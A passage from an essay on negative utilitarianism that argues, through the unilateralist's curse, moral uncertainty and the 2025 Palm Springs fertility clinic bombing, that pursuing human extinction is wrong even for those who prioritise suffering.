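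The group goes wrong even though nobody in it is biased or selfish, because the person with the highest estimate decides, and that estimate is usually too high. Bostrom and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone in this position hold back, for example by deferring to the law or to a majority vote. If they can't communicate with the others, they should act only if they think a majority would approve. Some people would also want everyone affected to have a vote, and a proposal to kill everyone would certainly lose.

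One objection is that lone dissenters have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the war in Vietnam when most of his colleagues presumably would not have. They reply that such successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. Extinction is also a poor case for acting alone, because nobody could correct the mistake.

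The opposite problem can arise when a plan needs everyone to take part, because one person can then spoil a good plan. Voluntary extinction would need everyone to take part, since a small group that went on having children could prevent it. Even if dying out by choice were best, the people least convinced of that would decide whether it happened.

### Which reasons survive certainty?

An agent who was certain that only suffering counts could dismiss some of these reasons. The others depend on facts about the world, so being sure of a moral theory doesn't remove them:

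| Reason not to pursue extinction | If the agent is certain that only suffering counts |
|---|---|
| The victims want to live | Has no weight of its own, but fear, pain and grief still count |
| The agent's moral theory may be wrong | Disappears |
| The act is irreversible | Still matters, because the agent may be wrong about how bad the future would be |
| It would destroy cooperation | Still matters, because other people can help to reduce suffering |
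| The most mistaken person acts | Still matters for mistakes about facts, but not for disagreements about values |
| An attempt may fail | Still matters, because survivors could suffer more |

The argument from the unilateralist's curse needs the most care, because Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone shares the same aim and differs only in estimating how well an act would serve it. If most people oppose extinction because they value happiness, someone who is sure of negative utilitarianism learns nothing from their opposition about whether extinction would reduce suffering. The relevant opinions are those of people who share the aim of reducing suffering. Tomasik, Gloor and the *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* all give that aim great priority, and all oppose trying to cause extinction. They have influenced one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent judgments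 would be, but someone who thinks they are all wrong has good reason to doubt their own estimate.

Nobody should be certain of such a theory. The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* cites formal proofs that every coherent theory of how to value different populations conflicts with at least one strong and widely held intuition. It uses these proofs to defend negative utilitarianism against the charge of being counterintuitive, but they also make it hard to justify complete confidence in any theory, including negative utilitarianism.

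### Palm Springs and the cost of failure

On 17 May 2025 a 25-year-old man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. The FBI called it an intentional act of terrorism and said he had targeted the clinic and held nihilistic views. In a recording that investigators linked to him, he said he was angry that he existed and that nobody had obtained his consent to bring him into the world.

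Moderators of antinatalist forums condemned the attack. Benatar's version of antinatalism, which rules out killing, gives no support to it either.

In June 2025 US prosecutors charged a 32-year-old man from Washington State with providing material support to the attacker, and said the two had shared extreme views against procreation and in favour of death. He died in federal custody later that month, so the allegations were never tested in court.

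The attack could never have brought human extinction closer, and even the clinic's stored embryos survived, according to the FBI. But it injured people and connected antinatalism with terrorism in the minds of many who had never heard the word before. Anyone who now wants to argue peacefully that people should have fewer children, or that suffering deserves more attention, has to deal with that association first. The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* had already warned that if negative utilitarianism became popular, some people might naively try to destroy the world, and it urged others to promote the view only in a form that made cooperation central.

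A more serious attempt could do lasting political damage. Forethought imagines a world in which small terrorist groups could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. Governments could remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction by forming a strong world government, but this would permanently increase authoritarian control and make the future 5 per cent less valuable. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Forethought uses the example to show that preventing extinction isn't always worth the loss of freedom and value it requires, but frightened governments might well form the world government anyway. A failed attempt to end humanity would give them a reason to, and so could help create the permanent totalitarianism that makes a long future frightening.
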